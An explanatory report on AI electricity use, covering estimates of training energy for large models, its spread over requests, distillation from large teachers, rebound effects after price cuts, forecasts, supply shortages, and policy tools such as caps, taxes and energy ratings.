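The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that it used 310 GWh of electricity. The calculation starts from 246 million hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips, each with a maximum power of 700 watts. It then multiplies by 2.03 for the other hardware, by a PUE of 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training typically draw about three quarters of their peak power:

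246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 GWh

The small difference from 310 comes from rounding. This is about 0.06% of the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025.

The number of chip-hours is the weakest part of the estimate because it rests on vague public statements by xAI and on assumptions about how much larger the run was than Grok 3's. Epoch AI estimates that the run emitted 154,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, while a Stanford estimate reported in AlgeriaTech News' *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* is 72,816 tonnes, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. If the Stanford researchers assumed the same gas-fired electricity as Epoch AI, their figure would correspond to about 150 GWh.

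Most training runs are smaller than Grok 4's. If energy use is proportional to the number of operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of Grok 4's total, would use about 62 GWh, and R1's would have used about 2.5 GWh. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a recent run probably uses less energy than this method estimates.

The final training run also uses only part of the electricity that goes into a model. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that final training runs account for less than 25% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, abandoned work and models the companies never release. If energy use is proportional to spending, the total is at least four times that of the final run, or about 1,240 GWh for a model like Grok 4.

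### Spreading the energy over requests

How much this adds to each request depends on how many requests the model answers before its developer replaces it. Suppose a model answers 1 billion requests a day for a year, or about one a day for each of ChatGPT's roughly 1 billion weekly users. That is 365 billion requests, and 310 GWh divided by 365 billion is 0.85 Wh per request. The table also shows the result for ten times fewer and ten times more requests.

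| Requests per day, for one year | Final run only | Final run and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8.5 Wh per request | 34 Wh per request |
| 1 billion | 0.85 Wh | 3.4 Wh |
| 10 billion | 0.085 Wh | 0.34 Wh |

Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt is 0.24 Wh, excluding training. The final training run alone would add more than three times that amount per request at 1 billion requests a day, and about a third of it at 10 billion. Ostrovsky estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model. Adding Google's figure to the table's lowest total for a training run with experiments gives a similar result, 0.58 Wh. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, every figure in the table would be about a fifth as large.

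Dividing training energy by the number of requests assigns the same amount to a one-line question and a long agent session. Dividing it by tokens would be fairer, and would assign most of it to people who use agents and long reasoning.

The same method can show when a large model is worth training purely as a teacher. Suppose its 70-billion-parameter student takes over requests from an older 405-billion-parameter model. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that models of these sizes use 0.09 Wh and 0.39 Wh per short request, so the switch saves 0.30 Wh each time. Offsetting a final training run of 310 GWh would take about a trillion requests, which is nearly three years at 1 billion a day or about 100 days at 10 billion. Including the experiments would make it four times as long. A teacher like R1, whose final run used 2.5 GWh, would offset that run in just over a week at 1 billion a day.

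If the company is going to build the large model anyway, the extra energy is tiny. Writing R1's 4 billion tokens at 2.5 J each, the top of the range for a 405-billion-parameter model on busy chips, would use about 2.8 MWh, less than a hundred-thousandth of the electricity used to train Grok 4. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers for every one it kept, the total would have been 28 MWh. One teacher can also serve many students, as R1 did with six. Ravindran and colleagues conclude that the expensive work of developing new abilities happens in a few large teachers, and suggest that distillation could spread those abilities to small, cheap models. They note that further improvements still depend on the large teachers.

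### Small models without a large teacher

Many useful models do not depend on a large one. The logistic regression for epilepsy surgery and the tree-based models for tables, for example, learn directly from the data. Varoquaux and colleagues cite industry surveys that found linear and tree-based models were the most used kinds of machine learning. The surveys date from before chatbots became widespread, but the models still suit the same work.

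Language models are a harder case. Ravindran and colleagues suggest training small, specialised language models by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, such as software tests and proof checkers. Experts would build each checker once, and developers could reuse it for every later model. However, in the research they review, reinforcement learning mostly sharpens abilities a model acquired in pretraining, whereas distillation can give it new ways of reasoning. This agrees with DeepSeek's results and means the plan will work best where the small model is already good at the subject.

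A small model with no teacher may still benefit from ideas from large-scale research. Epoch AI points out that modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which have far more computing power than most of their competitors. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies produced their own within months, some using several times less training computation.

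### The strong claim and the weak claim

"Small is sufficient" can be a strong claim, that developers should not build larger models, or a weak one, that people should use the smallest existing model that is adequate.

Small models' dependence on large ones is a serious problem for the strong form of "small is sufficient". DeepSeek's small model did much better with a large teacher than without one, and no other known method would clearly make up for the loss. But this doesn't show that teachers have to keep growing. R1 was an effective teacher with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training computation, and existing large models could still be used as teachers if nobody built a larger one. Students would then lose the chance to learn things that no current model can do.

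The objection barely affects the weak claim. The electricity used to train a large model is already spent, so someone who sends a request to its student model instead starts saving energy immediately. Most advocates make this weak claim. Varoquaux and colleagues accept that scale is sometimes useful, and da Silva Barros and colleagues only move requests between existing models.

If nearly everyone acted on the weak claim and chose small models, there could still be fewer teachers, because companies fund frontier training partly by selling access to their best models and that income might fall. Developers could recover some of it by selling their own distilled models, as Google does with Gemini Flash, but this is harder when competitors distil the model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained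 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as R1's students were trained on.

Frontier companies could respond by keeping their best models for themselves or for selected customers. They could also use forms of distillation that outsiders can't easily copy. Meta, for example, trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one that was still in training, so the small models saw as much data as the large one. If companies did this, small models would keep improving, but more of the good ones would come from the few companies that can afford to build a large model to teach them.

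## Whether savings per request would lower total consumption

The estimate that smaller models would save 27.8% of the electricity used for inference assumes that people would send the same number of requests whichever models they used. But smaller models are usually cheaper and faster, so people may use them more. That extra use could cancel part or all of the saving, which economists call the rebound effect.

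### How extra use cancels a saving

Total electricity use is the number of requests multiplied by the energy per request. If energy per request falls by 28%, the total returns to its old level once requests grow by 39%, because 0.72 × 1.39 = 1.00. The size of the rebound is the share of the expected saving that the extra use cancels:

rebound = 1 − actual saving / expected saving

| Growth in requests | Total electricity use, compared with before | Rebound |
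|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% |
| 10% | 79% | 26% |
| 20% | 86% | 51% |
| 39% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 115% | 154% |

With a partial rebound, below 100%, people still use less electricity than before. Above 100%, they use more, which economists call backfire or Jevons' paradox. The English economist William Stanley Jevons described this effect in *The Coal Question* (1865). Better steam engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power cheaper, and industry burned more coal in total. Jevons rejected the idea that using fuel economically reduces consumption, writing that "the very contrary is the truth" (quoted in *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing*, 2024).

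According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), some later economists thought backfire inevitable, while others denied that rebound happens at all. Writers on AI often call any rebound "Jevons' paradox", which makes a small one sound worse than it is. An explainer from the radio station Michigan Public (2025) notes that there is no paradox when rebound is small, because efficiency still lowers total consumption. Ignoring rebound is also common. *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS* (2026), which reviews a research series on computing within environmental limits, found that about 60% of the series' papers mention efficiency but only about 20% discuss rebound.

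According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound needs both an efficiency gain and elastic demand. Price elasticity is roughly the percentage by which use rises for each 1% fall in price. Suppose the energy and price of a request both fall by 28%. If the elasticity is 0.5, requests grow by 18% and total electricity use still falls by 15%. If it is 1, requests grow by 39% and total use is unchanged. If it is 1.5, requests grow by 64% and total use rises by 18%.

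The price of a request doesn't always fall by as much as the energy it uses. If a chip rents for $3 an hour and draws 1.2 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kWh, electricity makes up only about 3% of the rent. Better cooling that cut the electricity bill by 28% would lower the cost of a request by less than 1% and barely affect demand. A smaller model also needs the chip for less time, so the cost of a request falls by about as much as its energy use. Model selection is therefore more exposed to rebound than most other ways of saving electricity in a data centre.

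People can also use the savings to make heavier requests rather than more requests. Varoquaux and colleagues show that, over two decades, the computation needed for a single inference has grown faster than the price of computing has fallen. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that demand for reasoning models has no saturation point. A household stops running its washing machine when the clothes are clean, but a model can always reason for longer or check its answer again. This is a good reason to expect a large rebound, though it isn't a measurement of one.

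### Savings spent on something else

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) applies these ideas to AI and distinguishes several kinds of rebound. A direct rebound is greater use of the same product because it has become cheaper. An indirect rebound affects other products. For example, cheap AI encourages manufacturers to put it into speakers and refrigerators, and people replace working devices to get it. Apple's AI features, at launch, ran only on its newest iPhones. An economy-wide rebound changes whole industries, as electricity and the steam engine did.

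Money saved on AI can also cause an indirect rebound if it is spent on other things that use energy. By the chip-rental figures above, a dollar of AI computing uses about 0.4 kWh. At $3.50 a gallon, a dollar of petrol contains almost 10 kWh. Spending the savings on an accountant would use less energy than spending them on fuel, but a company that saved $1,000 by choosing a smaller model and spent it on fuel would use far more energy than it saved, even if it sent no extra requests.

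Some of these wider effects reduce environmental harm. Luccioni and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google accounted for almost 30% of companies' long-term contracts for renewable power in 2020, which helped developers finance new wind and solar farms. They also cite a Google study in which AI-assisted navigation cut emissions by an average of 3.4%.

Luccioni and colleagues' evidence of a direct rebound is that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million GPUs in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, although its chips had become more efficient. Shipment figures alone aren't enough to tell whether efficiency caused the increase. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and companies would have wanted more computing in 2024 even if chips had stopped improving, in which case they might have needed more chips for the same work. Luccioni and colleagues recognise this problem, and say companies publish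 too little for anyone to separate growth caused by AI from growth that "might have occurred regardless". They also warn that Jevons' paradox oversimplifies how efficiency, economic growth and behaviour affect each other.

Earlier data centres did not follow the Jevons paradox. From 2010 to 2018 their workload worldwide grew about 6.5-fold, but efficiency improved almost as fast and their electricity use rose by only 6%, according to a 2020 study by Eric Masanet and colleagues in *Science*. The pattern later changed in the United States, where data centres used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, according to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026), and more than 200 TWh in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026). Better efficiency therefore does not guarantee either a stable total or a rising one.

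### AlexNet as a test case

Varoquaux and colleagues offer AlexNet as an example of Jevons' paradox in AI. Its creators showed that a few GPUs could compete with tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Developers then used the method to train much larger models on many more GPUs, although one might have expected it to make training cheap enough for anyone.

AlexNet took five to six days to train on two chips, or at most 288 chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, more than 800,000 times as many, on far faster chips. This growth required efficiency gains, because nobody could have afforded a run of that size on the processors of 2012.

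But AlexNet's win in the 2012 image-recognition contest also convinced researchers and investors that large neural networks were worth paying for. Some of the later growth came from better results rather than lower costs, and would have followed even if training had stayed expensive. The size of the rebound also depends on what would have happened without GPUs. If researchers had kept to small statistical methods, they would have used very little electricity, and the rebound from GPU training would be far above 100%.

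AlexNet is therefore a convincing case of an efficiency gain that opened up a new use. It is weaker evidence about model selection, which replaces a working model with a slightly worse one. A 4% lower score makes people less likely to find new uses for a model, but they may still find some if it costs a quarter as much.

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) finds a similar pattern in later models and concludes that better hardware and algorithms seem to have increased demand for computation. This evidence has the same weakness, because developers also had other reasons to pursue better models.

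### What happened when prices fell

Price cuts in the summer of 2026 came close to providing an experiment. OpenAI had released three versions of GPT-5.6 on July 9: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the middle one; and Luna, the cheapest. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter customers could use Terra and Luna at half price. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its own prices by 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, under pressure from cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). With both discounts, Luna cost 90% less on OpenRouter than at launch, and Terra 60% less.

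OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use before and during the discount.

| Model | Price during most of the period | Tokens per day | Money spent, by these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% of the launch price | 13.8 times as many | 1.4 times as much |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times as many | 2.2 times as much |
| Sol | Unchanged | 1.1 times as many | 1.1 times as much |

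These figures imply elasticities of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra. If the energy per token had fallen as much as the price, both models would have used more electricity. Use of Sol, which launched on the same day but had no discount, stayed almost flat, which suggests that the price cuts caused most of the jump in use of the other two.

The jump doesn't prove that total electricity use rebounded, however, because many customers had switched from other models. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and about three quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. OpenRouter reports that OpenAI's tokens nearly doubled while OpenAI's share rose from 7.1% to 12.4%. If "nearly doubled" means 1.9 times, total tokens on the service grew by about 9%, and some of that growth would probably have happened anyway.

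Most of the price cut also didn't come from energy savings. In a passage that the developer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI says that software improvements reduced the cost of serving the models by 20%. Luna's price fell by 80%. When a company lowers prices by accepting less profit, the extra requests people send use more electricity with no efficiency gain to offset it.

When the discount ended on August 15, the price of Luna and Terra on OpenRouter doubled, yet customers used 38% more of the models' tokens per day than during the discount. That covers only six days, but it suggests that people had built the models into their work, or that use of the new models was growing regardless of price. Either could make growth look like a response to price.

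Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tried to isolate the effect of price by comparing sellers of the same open-weight model on OpenRouter. Because the model's quality is the same everywhere, differences in use are more likely to come from price. A 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens. Some of those tokens came from customers who moved between sellers, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends requests to cheaper sellers. Total demand must therefore respond less to price than this figure suggests, and they conclude that there is "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects" in the short run. The long-run effect could be larger, because over several years companies have time to build new products around cheap models.

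Other sources reach less certain conclusions. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall but finds some evidence of Jevons' paradox among the cheapest capable models, whose total use rose sharply as customers sent them longer texts and made more attempts. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) says only that falling prices and growing use are "consistent with" a rebound. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) states more firmly that total use grows far faster than efficiency per task, but this does not show that efficiency caused the growth.

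### Google's falling energy per prompt and rising electricity use

*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) contrasts the 33-fold fall in the energy used by a median Gemini prompt with the growing impact of data centres. Over the same twelve months as that fall, the number of tokens Google processed each month across its products and services rose 50-fold, from 9.7 trillion to 480 trillion, according to figures the company announced in May 2025.

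If energy per token had fallen as much as energy per prompt, the electricity for those tokens would have risen by about half. This is only a rough estimate, since the token count covers far more than the Gemini assistant. Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, according to its environmental report, but that figure includes video, search and cloud computing.

Much of the growth also came from Google's decisions, such as putting AI-written answers at the top of search results, where people received them without asking. Google would probably not have done this for billions of searches if each answer had used 33 times as much energy, so lower energy use helped make the growth possible. But competition with OpenAI also gave Google a strong reason to do it.

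Growth from any cause makes a one-time saving hard to see in the total. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. At that rate, total use would return to its starting level about ten months after a 27.8% saving, but it would still be 27.8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Rebound is only the extra growth that the saving itself causes, so a rising total doesn't show that choosing smaller models was pointless.

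### What other forecasts assume

Forecasts of AI's electricity use differ mostly in their assumptions about how much people will use AI and how fast companies can build data centres. In the base case of the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), data centres' electricity use grows from 415 TWh in 2024 to 945 TWh in 2030. *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) and many other papers repeat this projection. The IEA report also has three alternative scenarios for 2035. In November 2026, the agency published a slightly higher figure for 2030, about 1,000 TWh.

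The Shift Project, the French think tank that promoted digital sobriety, published a higher projection in 2025. Researchers at Schneider Electric, a French company that sells electrical equipment for data centres, modelled AI's electricity use in 2024. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) added AI to a model of the whole US energy system.

| Scenario | Main assumption | Electricity use |
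|---|---|---|
| IEA, base case | Recent trends in efficiency and AI use continue | 945 TWh in 2030, about 1,200 in 2035 |
| IEA, High Efficiency | The same AI services run on better hardware and software, including smaller models | About 970 TWh in 2035 |
| IEA, Lift-Off | People adopt AI faster and companies meet fewer shortages | Over 1,700 TWh in 2035 |
| IEA, Headwinds | Adoption is slower and shortages are worse | About 700 TWh in 2035 |
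| The Shift Project | The current expansion of AI continues | 1,250–1,500 TWh in 2030 |
| Schneider Electric, Sustainable AI | Developers and operators give priority to efficiency | 785 TWh in 2035, AI only |
| Schneider Electric, Limits to Growth | Shortages of power and equipment slow AI down | 510 TWh in 2035, AI only |
| Schneider Electric, Abundance Without Boundaries | Efficiency gains lead to ever more use | 1,370 TWh in 2035, AI only |
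| Kim and colleagues, baseline | The energy needed for each operation never falls | 420 TWh in 2030, 830 in 2050, United States, AI only |

The IEA's High Efficiency case uses about 230 TWh less in 2035 than the base case, a saving of 19%. The gap between its cases with the fastest and slowest AI adoption is about 1,000 TWh, more than four times as much. The agency assumes that people use the same AI services in the High Efficiency and base cases, which rules out any rebound. If greater efficiency led people to use AI 24% more, the saving would disappear.

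Schneider Electric's scenarios allow for rebound, since Abundance Without Boundaries combines better efficiency with the highest electricity use. Sustainable AI uses 50% more electricity than Limits to Growth, so in these scenarios shortages limit consumption more than good practice does.

Kim and colleagues calculate AI's electricity use as the number of operations, which a smaller model lowers, multiplied by the energy per operation, which a better chip lowers. They also varied how strongly demand responds to income and to price. In the baseline, a 1% rise in national income raises demand for AI computing by 2.5%. Raising that response to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%, which would bring the 830 TWh to roughly 2,100 TWh. Varying the price elasticity between 0.2 and 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5%.

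Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that prices have little influence, but the test can't show that rebound is small. They held energy per operation fixed, so efficiency never made AI cheaper and there was no large price cut to raise demand. A test of rebound would need to vary efficiency and price elasticity together.

Kim and colleagues' two efficiency scenarios show roughly how much growth would cancel a steady improvement in efficiency. In the slow scenario, chips improve by about 180% a decade, so electricity use would stay level if AI computing grew by about 11% a year. In the rapid one, performance doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, and computing would have to grow by about 34% a year to keep electricity use level. They consider the very low electricity use in the rapid scenario implausible and treat that scenario as a stress test.

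Regional forecasts vary just as widely. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati and Oluleye, 2026) covers 21 scenarios for Europe, in which AI adds between 73 and 723 TWh of demand by 2050. Growth assumptions alone produce this tenfold range, so a 28% saving from model selection would be hard to detect.

### Whether shortages set the total

Companies may already want more computing than they can get, and in that case model choice might not affect total consumption much. *AI for AI* describes AI as increasingly constrained by the electricity grid, which expands far more slowly. In 2025 the operator of Texas's main grid forecast 33 gigawatts of new demand from data centres. If those data centres ran constantly, they would use 289 TWh a year, more than all American data centres used in 2025.

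The IEA expects delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the agency's *World Energy Outlook*. *There's not enough AI* (2026), by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, collects similar statements from companies. In one, Amazon's chief executive said the company would spend $220 billion in 2026 and still not have enough capacity.

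Suppose a data centre has a 100-megawatt grid connection and more customers than it can serve. If its customers switch to models that need 28% less energy per request, the operator can serve 39% more requests, and the data centre will still use all 100 megawatts. The extra requests cancel the entire saving, a rebound of 100%, and they come from unmet demand rather than from lower prices.

Shortages would limit the "bigger is better" future too. Da Silva Barros and colleagues estimate that AI inference would use 111% more electricity if everyone switched to the best models, but there were not enough chips for that in 2025. Providers would have had to raise prices, limit use or make people wait. In the short run, shortages keep electricity use in both futures close to the most that existing equipment can draw.

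This argument is weaker over several years, because companies base how much they build partly on how much they expect to sell. If customers needed less computing for the same work and did not use the savings for other work, companies would probably cancel some projects. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) projects that the data centres of leading AI companies will use between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030, up from about 118 TWh in 2024, depending on how many sites they add, which the companies can still decide.

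Shortages are also an expensive and dirty way to limit electricity use. According to *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability*, the Virginia utility Dominion Energy has said that growing demand could force it to keep some fossil-fuel power stations open longer and build more gas plants. Hemmati and Oluleye expect that after 2030 companies will choose sites in Europe more for reliable power around the clock than for plentiful clean energy.

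### Limits on total use

Sobriety in négaWatt's sense means limiting demand, so someone who switches to a small model but sends twice as many requests has become more efficient but not more sober. Reliably lowering total consumption requires limiting the volume of use as well as the energy of each request.

AI companies already limit use, but not in a way that saves energy. Subscribers to ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, receive a quota of credits. When OpenAI cut its prices in July 2026, it left these quotas unchanged and charged fewer credits for its Terra and Luna models, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*. If the credits charged per token fell as much as Luna's price, the same quota would cover five times as many Luna tokens. A quota in watt-hours would allow more tokens only if the energy per token fell.

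The cap on total consumption that Ravindran and colleagues propose would guarantee a saving, but it would work best alongside smaller models, which would prevent most of the inconvenience to users. Based on figures from da Silva Barros and colleagues, if a worldwide agreement had limited AI inference to 83 TWh in 2025, providers could have answered only 72% of requests with the models people actually used. They could have answered all of them if everyone using an oversized model had switched to the efficient one.

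Luccioni and colleagues report that Ireland and the Netherlands have paused new data centres in certain regions. This protects a local grid but doesn't limit how much AI people there can use, since a data centre in another country can answer their requests. A national cap on inference would have the same problem unless it counted the electricity used abroad.

Taxes limit use less directly. After a 28% fall in price, a 39% tax would restore the original price and remove most of the direct rebound from lower prices. Luccioni and colleagues cite evidence that raising the price of energy or other resources can control some rebound effects. They mention a carbon tax on data centres and "digital degrowth", or deliberately limiting the scale of AI, but say such proposals remain on the fringes of the field.

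A tax on tokens could work against small models. For example, a tax of $1 per million output tokens would raise Luna's price by 83%, from $1.20 to $2.20, but Sol's by only 3%, from $30 to $31. A tax on electricity would avoid this because it would usually be higher for larger models. *Position* (2026) supports token taxes to reduce economic risks such as unemployment. It suggests waiting until AI has transformed economic growth before imposing the tax, so that cheaper AI can spread first. Someone who wanted to reduce electricity use would want the tax before that growth.

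Any of these measures needs data that companies mostly don't publish. Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* argues that rebound effects make voluntary pledges inadequate and supports laws requiring companies to disclose their environmental impact. Without figures for total energy and the number of requests, a regulator couldn't tell whether a company had saved electricity or just reported a lower average per prompt.

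The main argument against a cap on AI is that it would treat all uses alike. If the limit were binding, a hospital and an advertising company would compete for the same computing, and the advertiser might pay more. Luccioni and colleagues suggest favouring some uses over others, but someone would have to decide which. A cap on emissions from power stations, such as the European Union's, avoids that decision and covers every industry. It doesn't satisfy advocates of sobriety, who also want to reduce the use of clean electricity, but it may be the better tool for people concerned only about the climate.

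## Who chooses the model, and rules that favour smaller ones

A cap or a tax would affect everyone at once. Without one, the electricity AI uses depends partly on which model answers each request, and the person typing the request often doesn't choose the model.

### Users, developers and defaults

Users can pick a model if their chatbot offers a menu. Developers who build an app on someone else's model choose for all its users. The company that runs a chatbot chooses for everyone who doesn't pick a model. The table shows how much energy each could save by moving short requests from a 405-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter one, using Oviedo and colleagues' estimates of 0.39 and 0.09 Wh per request.

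| Who chooses | Requests a day | Electricity saved in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 50 | 5.5 kWh |
| The developer of a popular app | 1 million | 110,000 kWh |
| A chatbot company setting its default | 1 billion | 110 million kWh (110 GWh) |

The company's decision saves as much energy as 20 million users would by changing the setting themselves. But the 110 GWh saved is about 0.02% of what the world's data centres used in 2025, because short chats take so little energy. Defaults matter more when they determine how long a model reasons, how much it writes and whether it starts an agent.

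Few people change a default. In August 2025 Sam Altman said that before the release of GPT-5, only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers used a reasoning model on a given day, although they were paying for access to one.

### No energy figures for closed models

People who download an open-weight model can measure its electricity use with free software. Customers of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have to rely on outside estimates, such as those on the CLEER Dashboard, because none of the three companies publishes energy use by model. Google does give a figure of 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini prompt, but it covers the whole service, so it doesn't help customers choose between models.

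Customers also can't see which data centre handled a request or how clean its electricity was, as Verdadero, Drobnjak and colleagues point out in *Smarter, Smaller, Stronger* (2025), a UNESCO report. Someone who wants to use less energy with a closed chatbot therefore has to guess which model uses less from its name and price.

### Routers that choose for the user

OpenAI went further than a fixed default in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and gave ChatGPT a router that sent each message either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. OpenAI said the router's choice depended on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the message, whether it needed tools, and instructions such as "think hard about this". The company trained the router partly on records of when users had switched models by hand.

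A router like this could save energy by keeping easy questions away from the reasoning model. But most ChatGPT users had rarely used a reasoning model, so the router could also increase their use of one. Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning each day rose from under 1% to 7% within days, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

Yang and Armour found that thinking multiplies a model's energy use by 3.7 on average. If the share of requests sent to reasoning had risen as much as the share of users, electricity per request would have gone up by about 16% for free users and 39% for Plus subscribers:

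free: (0.93 + 0.07 × 3.7) / (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.7) = 1.16

Plus: (0.76 + 0.24 × 3.7) / (0.93 + 0.07 × 3.7) = 1.39

These figures are probably too high, since a person who used reasoning once in a day counts as a user of it. They also leave out any difference in energy use between GPT-5's fast model and the one it replaced. OpenAI published no energy figures for either, so nobody outside the company knows whether the router raised or lowered electricity use. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped routing automatically for free users and those on its cheapest plan, who would get the fast model unless they asked for reasoning.

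### Five attempts to influence the choice

Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers have tried to make energy count for more when people choose a model. Only one of the five main attempts is a law.

| Instrument | Whom it addresses | What it asks for | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Model developers | Test a model and accept a rating of one to five stars | Only if a buyer puts it in a contract |
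| AFNOR Spec 2314 (France) | Anyone who builds, sells or buys an AI service | Show that AI is needed, and publish an assessment before calling a service frugal | No |
| UNESCO's 2025 report | Governments, companies and users | Fund, label and buy efficient AI | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Record the model's energy use for regulators | Yes |
| IIT Madras framework (India) | Mainly public bodies | Use the smallest sufficient model and cap total use | No |

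### The AI Energy Score

The software company Salesforce launched the score in 2025 with Hugging Face, the AI developer Cohere and Carnegie Mellon University. It covered 166 models at first, according to ESG Today's *Salesforce, Partners Launch Energy Ratings for AI Models*. Testers run each model on the same type of Nvidia chip, give it 1,000 examples of one of ten tasks, such as summarising text or recognising speech, and measure the energy the chip uses. The models that use the least get five stars.

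Hugging Face's *AI Energy Score* describes its star ratings in two ways that can give different results. One divides the range from lowest to highest energy use into five equal bands. The other gives one star to the 20% of models that use the most energy, two stars to the next 20%, and so on. Suppose five models use 1, 2, 4, 10 and 100 Wh. With equal bands, the first four all get five stars and the last gets one. With equal shares of models, they get five, four, three, two and one.

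The rating is also less useful than it seems for choosing a small model, because testers award stars within size classes. For text generation there are three classes, divided at 20 billion and 66 billion parameters. A five-star model in the largest class can use far more electricity than a one-star model in the smallest. The stars help buyers who have already settled on a size, but those comparing sizes need the watt-hour figures, which the leaderboard also lists.

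The score doesn't measure answer quality either, though Hugging Face advises users to check accuracy and speed alongside it. *Position*, a 2026 paper on the energy tokens require (not the one on token taxes), recommends comparing models only at fixed quality and speed.

Taking part is voluntary. A company with a closed model can run the test itself and submit the log files with a statement that they are accurate. Buyers can apply more pressure by using Hugging Face's template contract clause, under which a supplier that doesn't disclose its energy use may be in breach. A government or large company that put this clause in its contracts could get figures that individual customers can't.

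### France's specification for frugal AI

France's standards body, AFNOR, drew up Spec 2314, the *Référentiel général pour l'IA frugale*, with the ecology ministry and more than a hundred contributors in the first half of 2024. It is not an official French standard and doesn't replace any legal duty. It comes closest of the five to the French idea of sobriety because it separates efficiency from frugality. Frugality means reconsidering the need and then settling for a result that is good enough.

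A service counts as frugal if it meets three conditions:

1. Its provider has shown that it needs AI, rather than a less resource-hungry way of reaching the same goal.
2. The developer, the provider and the customer all follow good practices to reduce its environmental impact.
3. They have questioned its uses beforehand, and those uses aim to stay within planetary boundaries (limits on climate change, water use and other pressures beyond which the Earth's systems may become unstable).

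The specification also gives a formula for a system's impact over a year:

impact = a × x + b + c × y

Here a is the impact of one request, x the number of requests, b the impact of training and other fixed costs, c the impact of retraining the model once, and y the number of retrainings. Suppose a company's system answers 10 million requests a year at 0.5 Wh each, took 3,000 kWh to train, and needs four retrainings of 500 kWh each. It uses 5,000 kWh for requests, 3,000 kWh for training and 2,000 kWh for retraining, a total of 10,000 kWh. Switching to a model that halves the energy per request would save a quarter of the total. The company also has to count training runs that failed.

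A provider advertising a service as frugal should publish these figures, the good practices it followed, and the harmful side effects it expects, such as a surge in use. A provider that claims its service does more good than harm may not count offsets or purchases of clean power. Google's published emissions per prompt would not qualify, because they include reductions for the clean power the company buys.

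AFNOR also tries to limit total use, which few guides to model selection do. It suggests that an organisation give its projects a carbon budget, or shut down an existing application of similar impact for each new one it launches.

The third condition is the hardest to check. AFNOR says its method can only compare two systems, so it can show that one chatbot has less impact than another but not that either stays within planetary boundaries. Nobody is required to check the other conditions either, although AFNOR's English summary, *General framework for frugal AI* (2024), invites customers and civil society to use the specification to judge companies' claims. The ministry hopes to give the ideas more weight, and Juliette Fropier, who coordinated the work there, presented a plan to lead a European working group that would develop a standard on AI's environmental impact.

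### UNESCO's measurements

Verdadero and colleagues, from UNESCO and University College London, tested three ways to save energy. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters to summarise, translate and answer questions, and compared its output with text written by people.

| Change | Energy saved |
|---|---|
| Lower numerical precision (quantization), three methods | 22%, 35% and 44% |
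| A user's prompt of 200 words instead of 400 | 5% |
| An answer of 200 words instead of 400 | 54% |
| A small model trained for the one task | 93–98% (15 to 50 times less energy) |

The specialised models also gave better answers than Llama on the kind of data they were trained on. Their quality fell on slightly different data, and they were less suited to products that must handle several tasks.

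Users can ask for shorter answers, but few will do so every time. A company can make shorter answers the default for everyone, which would save about as much energy as halving the model's energy use per token.

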